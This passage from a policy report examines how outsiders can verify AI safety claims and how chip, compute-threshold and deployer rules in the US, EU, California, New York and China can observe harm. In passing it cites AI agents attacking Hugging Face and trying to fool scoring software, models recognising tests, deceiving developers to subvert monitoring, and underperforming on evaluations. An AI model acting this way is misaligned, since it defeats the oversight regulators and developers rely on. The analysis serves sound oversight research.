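$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{23{,}500}\right)^{12{,}000} \approx 0.40 .$$

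Outsiders would do better to use software to pick out suspicious transcripts, but they would also have to test that software, because the AI agents that METR used for this at OpenAI were often unreliable.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Its criticism of the February report is evidence that these ties haven't prevented unwelcome findings. The point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic made this commitment voluntarily and could withdraw it, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

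Funding raises a similar concern. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. It has also chosen the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding such work, and no standard for what evaluators may see or how they should report it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or refute specific safety claims and publish the results. If an evaluator's access suddenly ended, outsiders could then at least ask about a specific published claim.

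### Tests inside secure hardware

Sometimes an outsider needs only the result of a test. Secure hardware could provide this without revealing the weights to the tester or the questions to the developer. The procedure extends attestation:

1. The developer and the verifier agree on a test program, including exactly what it may report. Both inspect its code and compute its hash.
2. A machine loads the program into a protected area of memory, which the machine's owner can't read or alter. The hardware signs the program's hash, and both sides check it.
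3. The developer sends the weights in encrypted form, and the verifier does the same with the questions. Each releases its decryption key only to the protected program.
4. The program puts the questions to the model, scores the answers and erases everything except the score.
5. The hardware signs the score together with the hashes of the weights and the program, and a random number from the verifier, which prevents the developer from reusing an old result.

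This arrangement reveals very little about the weights. A score from 0 to 1,000 carries about 10 bits of information, while a model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each contains about 1.1 trillion bits. As with other attestation, the verifier must compare the signed hash with that of the model in use, and the hardware's key must stay secret. For a large model, the protection must also cover many chips and the connections between them.

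The signature proves that the program produced the score, but a genuine score from a poor test is still weak evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of models are misaligned and that a test catches 20% of those without ever failing an aligned one. After a pass, the probability that the model is misaligned is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9} \approx 8.2\% .$$

The pass lowers the probability by less than two percentage points, no matter how secure the hardware is. Restricting the output also hides the transcripts, where testers have found much of the evidence that models recognise tests. The program could count remarks that show this recognition before erasing them, but only if its designers had included that check.

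### Employees as a source

Some important facts never enter a record. A manager may ask a team in person not to write up a worrying result, or researchers may rerun a test until the model passes and keep only the last run. An auditor could read every surviving file and miss both. Likewise, no one could have learned from the German wiki's edit history that OpenAI employees had known for weeks about their agents' messages there.

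A whistleblower may provide anything from a recollection to internal documents. Whistleblowers may be mistaken, hold a grudge or know only one part of the company, so an investigator will want documents or a second witness. Disclosure can expose trade secrets and users' data, and the whistleblower risks dismissal or a lawsuit. In a 2024 open letter, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, while many AI risks were not yet regulated.

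Employees' silence is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Park reports that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a public statement asking the US government to support ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development, but signing a policy statement is much less risky than revealing what happened at a meeting. Embedded evaluators could make disclosure safer, since Anthropic says they can speak directly to employees. A researcher could tell an evaluator which record to look for without taking anything out of the company.

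### Trade secrets and security

Developers have reasonable grounds for limiting access. Anthropic says that some of its safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of its computing and training are commercially sensitive. Leaked training methods could also help competitors advance faster, which would be a safety problem if those competitors took weaker precautions. METR's evaluators have examined Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, so each company has reason to worry about what they will remember when they examine a competitor.

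Concern about leaks is strongest when evidence leaves the company, particularly weights or training methods, and weaker when evaluators read records on site. If 1,000 employees already had comparable access and an evaluator was no more likely to leak than an employee, six evaluators would raise the risk of a leak by about 0.6%. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire to break into their systems. For the most sensitive records, they suggest letting only part of the audit team read them on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise them. A summary protects the records better, but the auditor also has to trust the system that wrote it.

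Evidence redacted from a public report can still be shared with selected readers. Brundage and colleagues propose giving full audit reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators. Mowshowitz accepts Anthropic's redactions as a condition of METR's investigation, but thinks Congress should obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary. METR could publish a hash of the unredacted version now, so that anyone who later received it could confirm that nobody had changed it.

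Some proposed laws would require deeper access, and the case for it strengthens as behavioural tests become less informative. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify safety claims about loss of control, including claims about models that governments buy for high-stakes work.

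## Where current rules act, and what can be seen there

Every law on advanced AI needs a trigger, a fact that decides who has to comply. Most current triggers are fairly easy to establish: how fast a chip is, how much computing went into a model, how much a company earns, or whether a service is open to the public. The harm lawmakers want to prevent is usually harder to observe, and evidence of it is often at a different layer from the trigger.

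### Rules on chips

The US export controls apply when a company wants to send an advanced AI chip to China or another restricted destination. Under the Commerce Department's October 2023 version, the main trigger was a total processing performance score of 4,800. The score is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 16,000. Anyone can calculate the score from the manufacturer's specifications.

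Tracing the chip after its sale is harder. Tavenner reports that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of these sales can hide a diversion. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, relies on trade data, intelligence, tips, companies' own disclosures and checks abroad.

The Chip Security Act would add technical checks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 26 March, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China (Bloomberg Law, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). In November, Congress was negotiating it as part of the annual defence bill, with a final text expected in December (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026).

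The committee's version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism that shows whether someone has illegally diverted exported chips. The department could choose location checks, periodic inspections or another method. Rehman, who has no legal training, argues that inspections should be random, since an owner who knows the date can move chips in advance. She also notes that stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the bill passes, because the department would have two years to assess them and two more to require them.

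The bill would also require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden destinations. In the IAPS trials, strict location checks failed to confirm perhaps more than half of the chips that were in the right place. If a company exported 100,000 chips, smugglers diverted 1,000 of them, and half of the rest failed the check, the department would receive up to 50,500 reports, of which about 2% would concern diverted chips. The bill allows reasonable time to verify or repair a mechanism before reporting, which should prevent some false reports. Placing timing servers closer to the declared sites should also prevent some.

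### Rules that count training computing

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as benchmark results and number of users.

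The developer of a designated or presumed model must test it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. It lists loss of control among the four risks that developers must always assess, and a tendency to deceive among the traits they should consider. So although the number of operations doesn't indicate whether a model is aligned, the threshold leads developers to do work that is relevant to alignment.

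These duties have applied since August 2025, with a longer transition for models already on sale by then. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model through an API or other technical means, ask for source code, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The largest fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

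California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. Its fuller duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, when they release a frontier model, summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists a model evading its developer's or user's control among the dangers the law covers. The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million, whereas the European maximum for a company with a turnover of $10 billion would be $300 million.

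New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought it close to California's law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the state's Department of Financial Services gets broad powers to make and enforce rules. Those powers could matter more than the act's current wording, because the department can later ask for different evidence without a new law.

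Illinois has passed a similar law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right first step for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

### Rules on applications

The AI Act also places duties on deployers of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. These duties would probably apply to the financial firm if its assistant assessed clients' creditworthiness, but not merely because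 the assistant moves their money.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit.

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services that generate text, images or other content for the public in China. The company offering a service is responsible for the content the service produces. If the company finds illegal content, it must stop the output, correct the model and report to the authorities. It must also act against users who break the law with its service. An inspector can check much of this by using the service. The Measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public, so they do not cover an agent used only inside a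 laboratory.

### The rules by layer

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Layer and trigger | What it aims to prevent | Can that be observed there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip export controls | In force since 2022 | Chips: performance and destination | Restricted countries getting advanced chips | Partly; a chip is hard to follow after its sale |
| Chip Security Act | Bill, under negotiation in the defence bill | Chips: export of a covered chip | Smuggling | Largely, if the checks are reliable |
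| EU duties for models with systemic risk | In force; AI Office can enforce since August 2026 | Training: over $10^{25}$ FLOP, or designation | Systemic risks, including loss of control | Not from the count; tests and internal records are needed |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Training: over $10^{26}$ operations; revenue for the fuller duties | Catastrophic harm, including from a model that evades control | Not from the count; the developer holds most of the evidence |
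| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Training: as in California | Much the same as in California | As in California |
| EU duties on deployers | Original date August 2026; Commission proposed a delay | Applications: use of a high-risk system | Harm to health, safety and basic rights | Some outcomes, but seldom causes inside the model |
| China's Interim Measures | In force since August 2023 | Applications: a service open to the public | Illegal and harmful content | Mostly, in the service's output |

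### Frontier models below 10^26

Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP, so a model can advance the frontier and still fall below the threshold in California and New York. Whether a model falls below it depends partly on which compute the law counts.

Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that California counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification toward a model's compute total. A developer that adds $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations of reinforcement learning to a model trained with $9 \times 10^{25}$ therefore crosses the threshold, though neither stage would alone.

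The European count is broader. The AI Act's introductory text also includes computing spent on generating synthetic training data, which California's definition doesn't mention. Suppose that a developer spends the following amounts on one model:

| Stage | Operations | Named in California's definition | Named in the EU's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | $7 \times 10^{25}$ | Yes | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data | $2 \times 10^{25}$ | No | Yes |
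| Reinforcement learning | $2 \times 10^{25}$ | Yes | Yes |
| Total under each definition | | $9 \times 10^{25}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ |

The model would be just below California's threshold unless the state read "material modifications" to include the synthetic data. Under European law the difference wouldn't matter, since both totals are far above $10^{25}$. The Commission's guidelines say that, as a rule of thumb, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if its changes use more than a third of the computing that went into the original.

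An outsider could struggle to check a total this close to the threshold. In the earlier example of 100,000 rented chips, the cloud provider's invoices gave a ceiling of $2.6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP for a month. The run would cross $10^{26}$ if the chips averaged more than about 38% of their top speed. The invoices don't show whether they averaged 35% or 40%, so the regulator would need the developer's logs to find out whether the law applied.

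One model above the threshold is enough to make a company a frontier developer, but the main duties still concern its frontier models. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model or begun to. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley, gives a similar definition for New York. If a company has trained one model with $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations and later sells a better one that took $8 \times 10^{25}$, it must publish a risk framework because of the first, but the law requires no release report on the second. A rival whose largest model took $9 \times 10^{25}$ has no duties under these definitions, however good the model is.

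High revenue doesn't close this gap. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York now uses revenue instead of computing power to decide which frontier developers count as large. But the revenue test applies only to companies that are already frontier developers, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that New York follows California on which models the law covers.

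Kaplan's statement doesn't establish that any particular Claude model is exempt, because the total counted under the law may include work that Anthropic's figure leaves out. Anthropic publishes system cards voluntarily, but if a model were exempt, the company would have no legal duty to report on it, and the public would depend on Anthropic's choice to continue publishing.

California's lawmakers acknowledged in the act that models behind the frontier, or from smaller companies, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. The act also requires a state department to review the definitions every year, starting in 2027. Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on ways to build a highly capable model below a training threshold, including by reusing existing models or using more computing power on each answer. None of the threshold rules Ansari compares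 places a duty on inference.

### Use before release

Developers use their most advanced models internally before they sell them, and the agents behind the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents were internal. Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must address the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and gives the office in writing.

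The state learns what the developer has found and chosen to include in the summary. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a developer that redacts a published document must keep the original for five years. These provisions make lying riskier, but they do less about a developer that hasn't searched its own transcripts, because a summary of a poor search can be honest and still raise no concerns.

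Incident reports have the same weakness. SB 53 requires one if a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. This is one of the few legal triggers that describe misalignment directly. But a developer can report only deception it notices, so the rule is most likely to miss models that deceive successfully.

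California counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face caused neither, so the developer would probably have to report it only if the agents' conduct met the test for deception. Their attempt to fool the scoring software might meet part of that test, but a lawyer could argue that fooling a benchmark is different from subverting the company's controls.

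Even a strict reporting deadline starts only once the developer knows of the incident. California allows 15 days from discovery, and New York will allow 72 hours. OpenAI had documented the Medicare incident by 12 August and told the Australian agency on 10 September. If a similar duty to tell the agency had applied, the warning would have been due by 27 August under the 15-day limit, or by 15 August under the 72-hour limit. Neither limit would have shortened the 54 days between the incident and OpenAI's record of it.

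European law has a similar difficulty with internal use. According to Ansari, Pistillo finds that the AI Act covers systems deployed inside a company, with only narrow exceptions, but regulators have done little to work out what the duties mean there. The AI Office can check a developer's account by demanding documents and testing models. To use these powers well, it needs a reason to ask about a particular model or event, and before release that reason will often have to come from the developer, an employee or a victim.

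*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, defends the law's reliance on developers on the grounds that companies have much of the expertise and the state can use the evidence they disclose to write better rules later. It also says that California will need to improve its ability to evaluate models and ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. Because California still needs to do both, SB 53 is easier to defend as a first step towards verification than as a substitute for it.

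### Duties on deployers and the records they hold

A bank that uses an AI system to score loan applicants has each application, the score, the officer's decision and, eventually, the repayments. These records could reveal that the system treats one group unfairly, but they rarely show whether the cause was the provider's training data, a change to the model, or the bank's own rules.

The bank may also have too few cases to notice a problem. Suppose that 200 people from one district apply each month, that 60% normally get a loan, and that the share drops to 50% after the provider updates the model. The standard error of the difference between two months is

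$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{200} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} \approx 0.05,$$

or five percentage points. Chance alone would produce a gap of ten points, up or down, in about one comparison in 23, so a bank that follows several districts will see such gaps often. If 50 banks with the same pattern combined their records, the standard error would fall to 0.7 points and the change would be obvious.

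The AI Act partly accounts for missing evidence. It requires deployers to keep only the logs that are under their control. Developers of general-purpose models, except some open ones, must also document the models' capabilities and limits for companies that build on the models. A description of known limits helps a bank choose and supervise a system, but the bank can't use it to explain a particular decision, and it won't include faults that the developer hasn't found.

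Human oversight has a similar limit. A loan officer can reject a score that contradicts the file, but can't recognize a wrong score that looks plausible. The oversight duty is most useful against errors that leave evidence in the application. Ansari cites Kontosis's finding that the Act places duties on upstream developers but leaves responsibility for harm during deployment substantially unresolved.

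Deployers' duties are useful despite these limits. Deployers often have the only record of what happened to the customer, and a duty to keep it preserves evidence for a later investigation. The rules are weak where they expect a deployer to detect misalignment from those records alone. A workable rule would also let an investigator match the records with the provider's logs and find out which model version was running.

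### Thresholds as a way to choose whom to examine

A regulator that can't examine every model needs a way to choose which ones to examine. Ansari accepts training-compute thresholds as a useful pre-screen, and cites Pistillo and colleagues' view that they need capability tests and monitoring after release alongside them. Critics can easily show that training compute is a poor measure of danger, and Hooker, whom Ansari also cites, calls thresholds shortsighted. If a threshold is used only to select models, the evidence about their conduct has to come from the examination that follows.

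A simple calculation shows when the selection is worthwhile. Let $p(C)$ be the probability that a model trained with computing $C$ is dangerous, $e$ the chance that an examination would catch and remove the danger, $H$ the harm it would otherwise cause and $k$ the cost of the examination. A regulator should examine the model if

$$p(C)\,e\,H > k .$$

Suppose a hypothetical examination costs $10 million and could avert $10 billion in harm. If it catches 80% of dangerous models, it is worth doing whenever the probability of danger exceeds 0.125%. If it catches only 20%, the probability must exceed 0.5%. A regulator gains less from selecting the right models when the tests are weak, as they are for hidden misalignment. Lowering the threshold for examination would mean examining more models, but it would not improve the examiner's ability to detect misalignment.

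The formula also suggests that a fixed threshold goes out of date. As training becomes more efficient, $p(C)$ will probably rise. At the estimated improvement of sixfold a year, a capability that takes $10^{26}$ FLOP today would take $10^{25}$ after about 15 months:

$$t = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln 6} \approx 1.29 \ \text{years}.$$

The regulator would then have to lower the threshold to keep selecting models with that capability. If it cares only about the most capable models of the day, it might instead raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow. The Commission can change the EU's threshold in response to better algorithms or hardware, so it has to decide which aim the threshold serves.

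The same defence is even stronger for location rules. Export controls and the Chip Security Act are meant to keep chips out of certain countries, so a critic can't fairly fault them for providing no information about alignment. Tavenner's interview with CSET's Feldgoise describes how location checks serve that purpose by generating leads for investigators and raising smugglers' costs. Rehman notes that the Act would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to record the location and user of every exported advanced chip. She wants this made compulsory because the record could later help verify a treaty on AI.

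### Three federal bills

At the federal level, outside examination of new models still rests largely on executive action. *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026) describes Executive Order 14409 as the framework for a voluntary pre-release review of frontier models. Gillibrand and four other Democratic senators complained in August that its standards for judging risk were opaque. More recently, the White House's AI task force, the SI Force, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

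Three proposals in Congress would put oversight on a legal footing. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ most in who would examine a model and when:

| Proposal | Status on 4 December 2026 | Who would examine models | Main power or duty |
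|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Revised version of a bill introduced in July | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards, but power to block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced on 3 December | Independent verification organisations | Approval required before a model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, released on 2 December | Government evaluators inside the companies | Tests before internal or external deployment; binding safety standards |

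The FRONTIER Act relies most on evidence from developers. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the July version with four colleagues, and that it went to two House committees. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of Trahan's revised bill. The Office of Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that under the July version, a new Commerce Department official would receive incident reports and license the outside verifiers. The department would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and rules for the verifiers.

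The July summary lists loss of control as a reportable incident and, unlike California, does not require death or injury. If the final text kept that wording, it could cover attacks like the one on Hugging Face. The list also includes a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls. As in California, this applies only outside a designed evaluation, so reporting would depend on the developer noticing the deception.

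Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, announced on 3 December in a news release carried by Targeted News Service, would give the government a firmer check at the point of sale. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system that would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. A developer that needs approval has a strong reason to give the verifier whatever it asks for. But the models in the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents were running inside OpenAI, so a licence required only for release would come too late to prevent that kind of harm.

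According to the comparison, only the SAFE AI Act would have the government test models itself, from inside the companies and before internal deployment. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline in November, and Targeted News Service carried the announcement of the draft text on 2 December. Maloy is a Republican, which makes the Act the only bipartisan proposal of the three. Jacobs says the aim is that Americans' safety "never depends on a company's promise" (Office of Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

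How far the evaluators could achieve this depends on what they could access. With only a chat window, they would face the same problem of evaluation awareness as any outside tester. With saved checkpoints, training data and the logs of internal agents, they could repeat experiments like those of Højmark and colleagues and look for incidents the company had missed.

The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, limit how fast a company's models improve or how much it puts into developing them, and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". An evaluator could check one input to development, computing, from job logs and cloud invoices. Measuring growth in capability would require repeated tests, in which a model might underperform. To judge whether human oversight is meaningful, an evaluator would have to see what the reviewers saw and how often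 they stopped an agent, and only the company's internal records contain that information.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. If training efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, training a model to a given capability would by then take about a fifteenth of the compute ($6^{1.5} \approx 14.7$). The Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt dangerous models would begin almost immediately, but until the evaluators were in place, the Secretary would have to rely mainly on reports from developers, their auditors, employees and victims to decide when to use it.
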